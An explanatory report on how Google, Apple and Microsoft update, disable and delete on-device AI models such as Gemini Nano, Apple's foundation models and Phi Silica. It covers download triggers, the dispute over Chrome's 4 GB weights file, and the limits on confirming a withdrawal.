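# Remote update, deletion and disablement of on-device AI models

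## What an on-device model is and what withdrawing one can mean

An on-device model is an AI model that runs from files on the user's own phone or laptop, sometimes within a browser, whereas most chatbots run on a company's servers. On-device models summarise recordings, suggest replies, correct grammar and flag likely scams. Many people received one through software they already had. Google's desktop browser, Chrome, has downloaded such models in the background since 2024, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. If the company later finds a fault in the model, or a regulator objects to it, the company has to deal with millions of copies on hardware it does not own. How far it can withdraw them depends on engineering, law and what "withdraw" means, since the word covers several different acts.

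The largest part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Chrome keeps the weights of its model, Gemini Nano, in a single file of about 4 GB named weights.bin. The size of such a file depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and how coarsely the developer rounds them. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters compressed to 2 bits each, which works out to roughly three quarters of a gigabyte.

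A model's weights need a runtime, the software that loads them and does the arithmetic. Microsoft ships the two together. The AI components described in its *Windows Copilot+ AI components* consist of models, supporting runtimes and code for the particular chip. But a company can stop the runtime without removing the weights, and anyone who copies the weights can keep using the model with a compatible runtime.

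Many on-device models also come with adapters, small add-on weight files that specialise the base model for one job, such as proofreading. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, a 2,048 × 2,048 table W of the base model's weights holds about 4.2 million numbers. A LoRA adapter might supply two smaller tables, B (2,048 × 16) and A (16 × 2,048), and the runtime then computes with W + BA. The adapter holds about 66,000 numbers, under 2% as many as W. Because it is a correction to one particular W, it is of no use with another, so Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) requires a new set of LoRA weights with every new version of the base model.

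A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, ration it or shut it off for everyone at once, because every request passes through the company's machines. Apple, for example, sets daily limits on features that rely on its server models. An on-device model can handle requests without sending them off the device. Summaries and smart replies on Android work in Airplane mode, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, a help page for the system service that manages Android's models. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the company cannot stop the model just by turning off something on its own servers.

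### The main models and how many copies exist

The main examples come from Google, Apple and Microsoft. Google puts Gemini Nano in desktop Chrome and in Android. Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip and picks a larger or smaller version, for instance with 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. *Expanding built-in AI to more devices with Chrome* (Sweeny, Beaufort and Sullivan, 2025) announced that computers without a capable graphics chip could run the model on the ordinary processor. On phones, Gemini Nano needs Android 14 or later and a supported device, and Google listed only seven phones for the newest version, Gemini Nano 4, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Apple introduced two on-device models in June 2026: AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple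 Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, needs 8 GB of memory. The larger model needs 12 GB, which rules out the basic iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). On a Mac, the models can take up to 14 GB of storage, twice the earlier maximum, according to *This tool frees up Apple Intelligence storage on macOS, but think twice* (Mendes, 2026). Microsoft's Phi Silica had 3.3 billion parameters at its launch in 2024, VentureBeat reported. It runs on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for AI work called a neural processing unit.

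Counts of installed copies are much less complete than the specifications. The best figure is for Android. *Gemma 4*, a post on Google's blog for Android developers, reports that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026 (McCullough, 2026). That figure counts devices that can have the model, which may exceed the number that have it installed.

Google has not published a figure for Chrome. Buckbee, who had built Gemini Nano into a web service, found in January 2026 that 40.7% of the service's 836 users had an eligible browser, language and type of computer, but a sample from one service is weak evidence about Chrome users in general.

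Apple has not disclosed a number either. Counterpoint Research (2026) put shipments of iPhones capable of running Apple Intelligence at over 450 million by the first quarter of 2026. That figure excludes iPads and Macs, and it includes phones that have since broken or whose owners never turned the features on. The 2.5 billion active devices that Apple (2026) reported to investors are only an upper limit, since they include every kind of Apple product, many of them too old to run Apple Intelligence. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, told investors that most users of enabled iPhones were using Apple Intelligence, but as iGeeksBlog pointed out, Apple did not give the number of enabled iPhones.

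Microsoft gives no figure for how many computers have Phi Silica installed, so only sales estimates are available for the Copilot+ PCs it runs on. IDC, a market research firm, estimated that these PCs made up 2.3% of Windows machines sold in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose*.

### Replacement, disablement and deletion

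Withdrawal here is the general word for any of three acts, provided the vendor begins it. (In EU product law the word has a narrower meaning.)

Replacement means overwriting the installed model with a newer or older version, so the device still has a working model afterwards. The vendor needs a working download channel and an updater on the device that will accept the new file. Chrome downloads a complete new model for every update because the weights can differ a great deal between versions. It keeps the old model running during the download, then switches to the new one without a pause. The vendor can reverse a replacement by sending out the earlier version again, but the user usually can't. For Chrome, Google describes an internal page that shows the installed version, but no control for going back to a previous one.

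Disablement stops a model or feature from running but may leave the weights on the device. To do this, the vendor must control something the software checks before it runs, such as a setting, a permission, or a configuration file the device fetches from a server. Microsoft, for instance, requires app developers to obtain special authorisation or a token before they can use Phi Silica. Because the weights need not be removed, the vendor can reverse a disablement as easily as it imposed it, and so can the user if the switch is in a settings menu. A technically skilled user may also get around it by loading the weights in another runtime, if one supports the file format.

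Deletion removes the weights from the device's storage, not just from its memory. Windows, for example, may unload Phi Silica when other programs need memory. The model then takes longer to start the next time an app calls it, but the weights stay on the disk. To delete a model, the vendor needs code on the device that has permission to erase the file. It also needs to control whatever triggers a download, or the device will download the weights again.

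Chrome already includes code to delete Gemini Nano from a device. It does so when free disk space runs low, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when the user has failed other eligibility conditions for 30 days. It can delete the model even while a prompt is running. Adapters can remain on the device for up to 30 days after the base model is deleted, though they are useless without it. A low-disk deletion is not a withdrawal in the sense above, since nobody at Google decided to withdraw the model, but it uses the kind of mechanism that a withdrawal would need.

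A deleted model can return to the device. After Chrome purges the model, it downloads it again only after a website or extension calls one of the AI functions. When users deleted the file by hand, Chrome downloaded it again unless they had switched off an "on-device AI" setting, 9to5Google reported, citing The Verge. 9to5Google found that setting on a Windows machine but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. In both cases, the model can return only because Google still offers the file. If a vendor deletes the weights and also stops serving them, the user cannot rebuild the model from what is left on the device and would need a copy from somewhere else. The vendor can reverse the deletion at any time by offering the download again.

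### Cases at the edge of the definitions

A company that hides the button for an AI feature but leaves the model's weights on the disk has disabled the model without deleting it. Something similar happened on the Mac in 2026, except that users turn the features off themselves. As of August, turning off Apple Intelligence with its single switch also removed the models from storage, according to UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026). macOS 27 came out the next month without that switch, and Apple's instructions now describe separate settings for Siri, email summaries, notification summaries and other features. TechSpot's *This script removes Apple Intelligence from macOS 27* reports that the system keeps the models on the disk even after users turn the features off, and downloads them again during updates. A free program called RemoveMacAI became popular because it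 erases the models, which take up about 12 GB, and blocks the new download. This is deletion but not withdrawal, because the user initiates it.

Hiding a feature's button may not disable the model. On Android, AICore serves several apps, including Recorder, which summarises audio, and Gboard, the keyboard that suggests replies. If Google removed the summary button from Recorder, Gboard could still use the model. A report that a company has "disabled the AI" therefore needs to specify whether the company stopped one feature or stopped the model for every app that can call it.

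Backups are harder to classify. If the vendor deletes the weights from a laptop but a copy survives on the owner's backup drive, the deletion has taken effect, because the definition concerns the device's own storage and the runtime can no longer load the model from there. But restoring the backup could bring the weights back, and the vendor would then have to delete them again. Google's pages on Chrome and AICore do not mention backups, so it is unclear how often this could happen with Gemini Nano. According to those pages, when AICore updates a model, the phone keeps the old version for up to three days so that it can switch back immediately if the new one fails. During that time, the replacement has taken effect even though the old weights are still on the phone. This precaution is sensible for an ordinary update, but if the vendor was replacing the old version because it was dangerous,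 a failure in the new one could temporarily undo the withdrawal.

The last case is a model that refuses more requests than its predecessor did. If the vendor has sent out new weights, this is a replacement, even if a user who relied on the refused requests experiences it as losing a feature. Refusals can also come from outside the weights. Phi Silica works with a separate content filter that checks both the prompt and the output. Developers can adjust how strict the filter is, although it always blocks the most severe category. If Microsoft tightened it, a user might see the same results as with a more cautious model, but the weights would be unchanged, so this would be disablement for one class of requests. A vendor could also ship a stricter adapter, and the base model would then behave as before wherever an app ran it without the adapter. The user may not notice any difference between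 these changes, but only replacement removes the original weights, which matters to someone worried about what those weights can do.

### Sending the order, carrying it out and confirming it

When a company announces that it has withdrawn a model, it may mean that it has sent the order, that devices have carried it out, or that it has checked that they did. Establishing one of these does not necessarily establish the others.

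To withdraw a model remotely, the vendor needs a channel to the device, and the software already on the device must be able to carry out the order. A program that shipped with no way to erase its model cannot do so on command until the vendor updates the program. The vendor's ability to withdraw a model therefore depends a good deal on decisions it made before anything went wrong.

An order to withdraw a model works only if the device carries it out. Chrome checks for a new base model when the browser starts and for new adapters once a day, so a laptop that stays shut checks for neither. A phone in Airplane mode doesn't receive the order and can keep running the old model, because the model works offline. Users can also deliberately obstruct a withdrawal by blocking updates or copying the weights elsewhere beforehand.

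To confirm that a withdrawal worked, the vendor needs a report from the device about the specific change it intended. A report that the new version has arrived does not establish that the old file is gone. In Chrome, the user can look up the installed version on an internal page, but a website that uses the model cannot query it. Google's description of model management does not cover what Chrome reports to Google.

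If a withdrawal has taken effect on n(t) of the N installed copies of a model by time t, its reach is the share n(t)/N and its residue is the remaining N − n(t) copies. For example, if N is Google's 140 million Android devices, a reach of 99% after some months would still leave a residue of 1.4 million devices.

Both measures depend on which act is being counted. A phone in AICore's three-day window counts towards the reach of the replacement, but it belongs to the residue if the aim was to delete the old weights. Both measures also require N. Google has published something close to N for Android, but nobody outside the companies knows it for Chrome, Apple's devices or Copilot+ PCs. Even if one of those vendors announced how many copies it had withdrawn, outsiders could not work out how many remained.

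## Models delivered as separate downloads in Chrome and Android

Google delivers Gemini Nano separately from the software that runs it. On a computer, Chrome downloads the weights some time after the user installs the browser. On a phone, AICore downloads them for the whole system. Google can therefore replace the model without releasing a new version of Chrome or Android, and Chrome and Android have to keep working when the model is missing. A vendor would need much the same mechanisms to withdraw a model.

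### What starts a download in Chrome

According to Google's guide to model management, the model downloads separately from the browser, when a website first calls one of Chrome's AI functions, such as Summarizer.create(), which opens a session with the summarising tool. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a developer's article from May 2026, adds that the user must have interacted with the page first. The Prompt API, which Chrome 148 turned on by default that month, lets a web page send free-form instructions to the model. All websites share one downloaded copy of the model.

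Google describes one exception. A website can call a function named availability() to check whether the model is there. If it does so soon after a fresh profile starts up, and Chrome's scam detection is using Gemini Nano, the check can itself start the download. (A profile is the folder where Chrome keeps one user's settings and data.)

Scam detection can also cause Chrome to download the model, even if no website calls an AI function. In October 2025 a developer posting as vvanglro hulk started a thread called *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (2025). The developer had turned off every related option and deleted the model folder, but Chrome kept restoring it. Thomas Steiner, who works in developer relations at Google, first replied that a website must have called create(). When the developer ruled that out, Steiner explained that scam detection now used the model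 too, and said he knew of no way to turn scam detection off.

Chrome also had a background download that required no action from the user. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger* (June 2026) reported that this download ran on every eligible computer. It also described a proposed change to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that would make Chrome wait for a sign that the person used its AI features. The change was still in review, and it left the unconditional download in the code. Google told Ars Technica for *Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new* (2026) that the factors affecting the download include the computer's hardware, "account features" and visits to websites that use the model, but that this list was not complete.

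To keep a deleted model off people's computers, Google would have to close all of these routes or stop serving the file.

### Choosing a version

To choose between versions of the model, Chrome measures how fast the graphics chip runs a shader, a small graphics program. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a computer with less than 3,000 MiB of graphics memory, or one that would generate fewer than 5 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, gets a version that runs on the main processor. That version takes up about 2.7 GB, compared with 4 GB for the graphics version, and needs about 15 GB of memory and four processor cores. A computer that doesn't meet the requirements for either version gets no model.

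The two files had different version numbers in May 2026, so Google would need to replace both to withdraw the model from every computer. It is less clear how the files correspond to the variants with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters that Google mentions. According to the article, the graphics version can run in a "highest quality" or a "fastest inference" mode, but the code that would explain the difference is not public.

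The computer also needs an unmetered internet connection and far more free space than the model will occupy. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that Google's help page now lists a requirement of about 20 GB. If the connection drops, the download later continues from the same point. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes when the browser is next opened, if that is within 30 days.

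### The component updater

The weights reach the computer through Chrome's component updater, which updates other parts of the browser. It checks Google's servers for the latest version of each component, downloads it and registers it with the browser. According to Chromium's documentation, the updater normally starts checking six minutes after the browser opens and waits a long time between updates. On that schedule, if someone closes Chrome after five minutes, it would not check for a new model or download one.

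Each component arrives as a CRX file, a ZIP archive that Google signs with a private key. Chrome checks the signature with the matching public key. The component's identifier is the first 128 bits of that public key's SHA-256 hash, a kind of fingerprint, written in the letters a to p. An archive signed with any other key would not match the identifier. Gemini Nano's archive also contains a signed list of hashes for the files inside, so Chrome can detect a change to any of them. Someone who controls the network could block a replacement model but could not pass off a different model as Google's.

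Chromium's developers say the main drawback of components is that Chrome has to cope when one is missing. If a feature needs its component, they can build a copy into the browser, though they advise against it. Google did not build in Gemini Nano, which at 4 GB would have made the installer enormous. The model is easier to withdraw as a result, because Chrome has no built-in copy to fall back on. When the model is missing, the AI functions report that it is unavailable and the rest of the browser keeps working.

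The updater can usually save bandwidth by sending only the differences between two versions, but it always sends the whole model. Replacing the 4 GB model on 100 million computers would mean sending 400 petabytes. Deleting it would require sending almost no data, if Google had a way to trigger the deletion remotely.

Separate channels deliver the weights, the runtime and the instructions that turn a general model into a summariser. The runtime is a closed-source library that ships inside Chrome, so Google changes it by updating the browser. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by an engineer at Island, which makes a browser for businesses, traced the summariser's instructions to Optimization Guide, a Chromium service that downloads dozens of small models for the browser's own use. The summariser's package there held an empty model file and a configuration file containing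 the prompt. Google can therefore change what the summariser does by rewriting the prompt, without changing the weights.

### Replacing and deleting the model

Chrome checks for free space when it first installs a model, but not when it replaces one. A laptop with 10 GB free could not install Gemini Nano for the first time, but it can update a copy it already has. The other requirements still apply, so a laptop that has since moved to a metered connection may keep the old version.

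Google says it releases updates "on a regular basis", but they seem to be infrequent. Island's engineer, writing in June 2026, had version 2025.8.8.1141 of the model. The first part of that number appears to be a date, which would make the model ten months old at the time.

Chrome deletes the model under several conditions, including a 30-day eligibility rule that can consider whether anyone has used the model as well as what the computer can handle. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* gives 5 GiB as the threshold for deletion when disk space is low. Deletion can interrupt a page that is using the model, so Google warns web developers to plan for it. The interruption is a nuisance for developers, but it would make a withdrawal more effective because a browser tab left open for weeks could not keep the old model in use.

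### The dispute over the 4 GB file

On 4 May 2026 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who blogs as That Privacy Guy, published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. He argued, in part, that Google needed consent under European privacy law, and he based his complaint on an unusually detailed record of one installation.

Hanff created a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A program loaded each page, waited five minutes and moved on to the next. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. On 29 April Hanff noticed 4 GB of model weights in the profile.

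macOS keeps its own log of changes to files, which Chrome cannot edit. According to that log, Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April, started unpacking the download at 16:47:22 and moved the weights into place at 16:53:22. The whole process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's settings file listed the same version number as the log, and showed that Chrome had measured the computer's graphics memory and made one attempt to check that the model worked.

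This is strong evidence that Chrome can install the model without anyone asking for it, but weaker evidence about the cause. The audit was loading other people's websites on a new profile, and one of them may have called availability(), the exception Google describes. But Hanff also found that Chrome had switched on an internal flag named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload. That flag and the code Windows Report later described make the background download the more likely explanation.

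Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* repeated part of the test. The reporter found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. It appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* found no weights on any of the Chrome 148 systems its staff could check. This sample is too small to show how common the download was, but mixed results would be expected if Google was choosing computers by hardware and enabling the feature in stages.

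Hanff's most quoted claim was that Chrome restores the file whenever the user deletes it. The file-system log does not cover this. Hanff relied on reports from Windows users, and reasoned that a Mac would behave the same way because Chrome's settings would still list the computer as eligible. Engadget's reporter tested the claim directly by deleting the folder from the first Mac, and the weights were back several minutes later. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) also reported that the file returned when the user restarted the browser.

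If a person deletes the model's folder by hand, Chrome probably downloads it again, because the computer is still eligible and Chrome finds that a component is missing. This is an inference from Hanff's records and the design of the updater, but it fits Google's warning, reported by Kerns, that removing the files manually does not prevent later downloads. Google's guide to model management says that after a purge "Chrome does not automatically re-download the model", but a purge is a deletion that Chrome carries out itself, usually for a reason that would also prevent a new download. For example, if Chrome deletes the model because the disk has less than 5 GiB free, it won't download it again until the user has cleared about 20 GB.

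The dates may also explain some of the difference, because Google last updated the guide on 12 November 2026, six months after the tests, and may have changed Chrome's behaviour in between. The guide is also written for web developers, who need to know that their own page must call create() again after a purge, though a call from any other website would restore the model too.

The return of hand-deleted files does not show that a withdrawal by Google would fail, because Google would presumably use Chrome's own purge, and it controls the servers that supply the file. The dispute does show how little of the process users could see. For months, people who found and deleted the file had no obvious way to keep Chrome from downloading it again.

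### The setting that removes the model

That changed gradually during 2026. In January a browser enthusiast spotted a switch labelled "On-device GenAI" in Canary, Chrome's early test version, according to ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection*. Google says it began giving the setting to ordinary users in February. In early May, Android Authority noted that the setting still wasn't available to everyone, and heise online could not find it on its computers. By August, Google's help page listed it as "On-device AI", in the System part of Chrome's settings.

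Chrome's switch for on-device generative AI models is on by default, according to *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*, a guide for Windows users. Turning it off deletes the installed models and stops Chrome from downloading or updating them. Turning it back on allows downloads again. Some second-hand evidence suggests that the switch works. Staff at the fact-checking site Snopes turned the switch off and the model did not come back, according to Particle.news' *Chrome Is Downloading a 4GB On‑Device AI Model to Some PCs*.

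Engadget pointed out that Hanff had overlooked this setting. Hanff's records do contain a flag that makes the setting visible, and it was part of the same rollout as the background download. This shows only that Chrome enabled the setting and the download together, but Hanff took it to mean that the download begins before the user has any chance to refuse. A joint rollout would also explain why heise's computers had neither the file nor the setting.

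The setting shows that Chrome can delete the model on command and keep it deleted, which goes further than a low-disk purge. Using it is not a withdrawal, because the user controls the setting. Scam detection depends on Gemini Nano, so deleting the model removes a security feature along with the writing tools, as a withdrawal would too.

### How AICore manages the model on Android

On Android phones, apps that use Gemini Nano share one copy of the weights, held by AICore. AICore runs the model on each app's request and returns the answer. Google presents this as a convenience for developers, who don't have to distribute a model of several gigabytes or keep it up to date. When a model is withdrawn, a single replacement covers every app that reaches it through AICore. The apps' developers don't have to release anything, and they can't keep the old version.

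AICore has no direct internet access. Its requests, including those for model downloads, go through a companion app called Private Compute Services. Google publishes that app's source code, so outsiders can examine what kinds of request it allows. On the phone, AICore can connect only to certain system packages, and Google can change the list of those packages only with a full Android update.

Google designed these restrictions to protect privacy, but they also affect how it can withdraw a model. An order to replace the model has to come through Private Compute Services, so a phone on which that app isn't working would presumably keep its current version. If Google needed a new system package to control AICore, it would have to wait for a full Android update to add the package to the list. Since AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers, Google could not use it to identify users misled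 by a faulty model.

AICore's three-day fallback means the phone doesn't have to download gigabytes again if an update fails. Google says the system clears the old files once it has confirmed that the new version is stable.

Restoring the old version is a problem if that version is unsafe. Suppose scammers have found a phrase that makes the current model pass their messages as genuine, and Google sends out a corrected version. If the new version crashes on one make of phone, AICore will restore the old one on those phones, and the scammers' phrase will work again. The owners would have no reason to notice, because summaries and suggested replies would still work. Google does not explain what counts as an error, or whether phones report the rollback to it.

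Google could avoid this by having AICore delete the old version as soon as the new one arrives, but a phone on which the new version failed would then have no model until Google fixed the problem. Losing proofreading help would be minor. Losing scam detection would be more serious, because a flawed model may still be better than none. Google could also keep the old files but block AICore from running them. Either option would require AICore to treat an urgent withdrawal differently from a routine update, and Google does not describe a way to do this.

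The fallback delays deletion even when the update succeeds. The three days start when each phone receives the new version, so a phone that updates three weeks after the release may hold the old weights until day 24. Three days is short compared with the delay for a phone that stays switched off. The fallback would matter most if Google had rushed the replacement, because the update would be more likely to fail.

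### What Google can do on each platform

Google describes in some detail how both systems normally work, but not how it would withdraw a model in an emergency. The table separates what Google or outside tests have documented from inferences based on the design.

| Act | Chrome on computers | AICore on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Documented. Chrome downloads the new version in full and switches to it. | Documented. AICore installs the new version and can go back for up to three days. |
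| Disablement | Documented for users and employers. Inferred for Google. | Inferred. |
| Deletion | Documented for low disk space, employers' policies, lost eligibility and the user's setting. Inferred for an order from Google to all computers. | Documented for the old version after an update. Inferred for the current version. |

Replacement with an older version is less certain than the table suggests. Chrome's updater looks for the latest version, so Google would probably have to repackage the old weights under a higher version number. On Android, the phone can restore the older version by itself only while it still has the old files.

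The flags that Hanff found in Chrome indicate that Google's servers can signal to a browser whether it is eligible for the model, and remote configuration of that kind could probably also turn features off. Google could also remove or alter the runtime in an ordinary browser update, which would leave 4 GB of weights on the disk that Chrome could no longer load. On Android, every request passes through AICore, so a version that refused requests would disable the model for every app that depends on it.

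Google could delete the model from Chrome by tightening the eligibility criteria so that no computer met them. Under the rule as Google describes it, the weights would then stay for up to 30 days. Publishing an empty version of the model might be quicker. Google already includes an empty model file in the summariser's package, but nobody has shown that Chrome would accept an empty base model. Hanff's logs also show that a separate Google updater, which runs every hour, had fetched a small control file that tells Chrome where to find the weights. By changing that file, Google could at least stop new downloads and perhaps trigger deletion of the weights.

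AICore must already contain code to erase a model, since it clears the old version after every successful update. Google has not documented whether it can make AICore erase the only version on a phone. If it can, it would also have to stop AICore from downloading the model again when an app next requested it.

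## Models delivered with the operating system by Apple and Microsoft

Google can replace Gemini Nano without changing Chrome or Android. Apple's and Microsoft's model files are also partly separate from the operating system, although the companies present the models as part of it, so they may be able to withdraw a model without changing the rest of the system. Apple stores each model file in its own sealed container, and Microsoft updates Phi Silica about once a month. Their arrangements differ from Chrome's mainly in which versions of the model and the system can run together, and which files people can remove.

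### How Apple stores its models

On a Mac, the models are in a system folder named AssetsV2. macOS manages this folder and restricts access to parts of it, according to Burke's *Can you delete Apple Intelligence data on Mac to free up storage?*, published by a company that sells cleaning software. Apple packs the models as cryptexes, sealed disk images that macOS attaches to its file system at startup. The Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company worked out the details from system logs and counted 23 such images on macOS 15.5, totalling 7.2 GB (*Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival*, 2025). One held security certificates. Judging by their file names, the others included a base model with 3 billion parameters, a smaller one with 300 million, an image generator, and separate add-ons for proofreading, summaries and email replies.

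Shortly after startup, a background service called mobileassetd sends macOS requests to attach the images one at a time. For each image, macOS validates a signed manifest and then checks the root hash, a fingerprint of the image's entire contents, so the check fails if anyone has altered the image. On the Mac in the article, checking and attaching all the images took 0.78 seconds. It is unclear whether macOS would also reject a genuine image that Apple had since withdrawn.

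Apple changes the collection one piece at a time. By macOS 26.2, it had added ten images and removed five, bringing the total to 28, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026). The new images included add-ons for drafting replies in Messages and suggesting items in Reminders. The five it removed included one that classified urgency and another labelled as a safety guardrail for language.

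Both articles conclude that Apple installs the images with macOS updates but could also update them separately. The evidence that they are installed with macOS updates is that every image in the log has the same build time, to the second, as the system's own images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Apple is unlikely to have finished 23 images of very different sizes in the same second. The time may be the build time of the file-system software that wrote the log.

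### Whether Apple can change a model without a system update

Apple is clearer about its normal practice. Its *SystemLanguageModel*, a reference for developers whose apps use the on-device model, says that Apple updates the model "in routine OS updates". It lists one version for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to check a device's system version to tell which version of the model it has. That method would fail if Apple changed the model between system updates, so Apple probably doesn't do this on released systems.

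Apple delivers the model files separately from macOS. After someone installs macOS 27, the Mac downloads the model the next time it is online, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026). An app that requests the model during the download gets a "model not ready" status, and the rest of the system works without the model.

Apple's update servers offer files through a catalogue. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS 26 Tahoe updates* (2026), a Mac looking for a system update checks whether it belongs to a test programme and how long ago it last looked, then downloads the catalogue and searches it for newer versions. A patent application from Apple, *Secure Delivery of Assets to a Trusted Device* (Basile, De Atley and colleagues, 2022), describes a single system that delivers both software updates and other assets, with components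 that verify one another. The system Apple runs may differ from the one in the application.

If the models come through a similar catalogue, Apple could probably add an entry to offer a new model without updating the operating system. One developer recalled that this happened in the first test release of the version 26 systems, when testers got a model update through the Apple Intelligence settings. There seems to be no public example from a released system.

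Apple has a faster channel for urgent security fixes. Since version 26.1, it has been able to send Background Security Improvements, small patches that arrive between system updates. They cover the Safari browser, its WebKit engine and "other system libraries", according to Help Net Security's *Apple starts issuing lightweight security updates between software releases*. Apple can temporarily remove a patch that causes compatibility problems, so the channel already supports a kind of withdrawal. Its predecessor, Rapid Security Responses, used cryptexes, the same kind of container that holds the AI models. Apple said those patches took effect as soon as the device restarted because the system did not have to reseal its main volume.

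This channel could be well suited to replacing a dangerous model, but Apple has not documented using it this way. As of August 2026, Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* listed a single release, from 17 March, which patched only WebKit. A replacement sent through this channel could also miss some devices. According to Apple's *About the security content of Background Security Improvements* (2026), the patches are available only for the latest versions of the systems. Users can also turn off automatic installation, in which case the device has to wait for a later system update.

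Apple's documented way to replace a model is therefore to release a system update and wait for people to install it. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* records only one new model between the 26.0 and 27.0 systems, announced in February 2026 for version 26.4. In an emergency, Apple could presumably issue a small system update that did little except replace the model. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the update process installs only code that Apple has signed and checks which system versions it may install. A user who preferred the old model could reinstall the old system only if Apple still authorised it.

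Disabling a model may not require a system update. According to Apple, Apple Intelligence doesn't work on a device bought outside mainland China if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there. The operating system must therefore check location and account region before it runs the features. Apple does not explain whether it could use the same check to stop a faulty model worldwide.

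### The end of the single switch

Until macOS 27, Mac users could delete Apple's models with the single switch for Apple Intelligence. Burke notes that Apple's support pages for macOS 15 and 26 mentioned the deletion but not how long it took or how much space it freed.

A user named Svetlin complained on MacRumors' forum that iOS 27 had downloaded about 9 GB of models without permission. Svetlin had kept Apple Intelligence off since iOS 18 and remembered that turning it off had freed the space the models used. Another user in the thread reported clearing the models from a 64 GB iPad by filling it with music and then deleting the music. If that account is right, the iPad removed the models to make room, much as Chrome does when a disk is nearly full.

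Someone else in the thread guessed that the switch would return in an upcoming version. It was still missing from macOS 27 and iOS 27 in late September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence is eating up to 30GB on some Macs* (2026). Apple's instructions for turning off individual features include a way to go back to the older Siri, but no way to remove the models.

The change took a deletion control away from users but probably not from Apple. Apple's systems download new models and remove older ones around the time of a software update, so they still contain code that erases models. Apple could presumably use that code to withdraw a model.

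Version 27 also increased the number of copies that a withdrawal would have to reach, because the model arrives on eligible devices whether or not the user wants it. Under version 26, a person who never turned Apple Intelligence on, or who later turned it off, might have no model on the device. Outsiders can now estimate the number of installed copies somewhat more easily, because it should be close to the number of eligible devices on version 27 in supported languages and regions.

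### What happens after someone deletes Apple's models

AppleInsider tested manual deletion on a Mac for its guide *How to remove Apple Intelligence models & reclaim storage in macOS 27*. The tester had to start the Mac in Recovery, a separate repair mode, to delete the main model folder. MacDailyNews reports that the storage settings attributed 27.59 GB to Apple Intelligence before the deletion and 3.07 GB afterwards. The Mac then started normally, which is further evidence that macOS can run without the models. But the system can try to reinstall them.

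Free space on the disk rose by only about 14 GB, although the figure for Apple Intelligence in the storage settings fell by more than 24 GB. The settings therefore seem to overstate how much space the models occupy. The true figure in this test was close to Apple's stated maximum of 14 GB, whereas the settings on other Macs have shown 20 to 30 GB. Apple warns that the total can rise temporarily while old and new models overlap, but hasn't explained the discrepancy. This makes the most accessible measurement on the Mac unreliable for checking a deletion from outside.

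RemoveMacAI, the free removal tool, uses macOS's own asset service to remove the models while the system is running, according to Zorz (2026), in *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models*. System Integrity Protection, which guards the system's files, stays on throughout. The tool also installs a configuration profile, a file of settings that the user has to approve. The profile applies Apple's own restrictions and redirects each removed model's download to a closed port on the same Mac, so the download fails.

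The tool thus relies on two abilities that Apple built: removing a model through the asset service and changing where the Mac looks for it. A vendor would need both abilities to withdraw a model and keep it from returning. Because a hobbyist's program can use them on one Mac with the owner's approval, the lack of a deletion function is unlikely to prevent Apple from withdrawing a model. This does not establish that Apple can trigger them remotely on every Mac.

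The removal affects Apple's own features, but other companies' apps also lose access to the model, and so does the action in Apple's Shortcuts app that sends it requests. Dictation keeps working because its speech models are separate. If the owner reverses the change, macOS downloads the models again when a feature needs them. *Apple may have to officially support Apple Intelligence removal on Macs* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported a suggestion that Apple would have to offer its own removal option to protect sales.

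### How Microsoft updates its AI components

Microsoft describes its AI components on Copilot+ PCs as part of Windows, and Phi Silica as "included inbox", meaning that it comes with the system. But Microsoft says it updates these components through Windows Update separately from the larger updates that add features to Windows. Phi Silica can therefore change while the Windows version stays the same. Apple has not documented that this can happen with its own model.

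Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to Phi Silica, version 1.2608.951.0, for PCs with Intel chips. Windows Update downloads and installs it automatically, and it replaces the previous month's model update, which had its own number. The owner can find the new version by name in the PC's update history, so a replacement is easier to check than on Apple's systems, where the owner has to infer the model from the system version.

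Phi Silica is updated separately from Windows, but the PC must already have the latest cumulative update, the regular Windows package that includes earlier fixes. If someone has paused Windows updates, or if the latest one keeps failing, the PC doesn't qualify for the new model. An urgent replacement might therefore require installing the Windows update before the new model.

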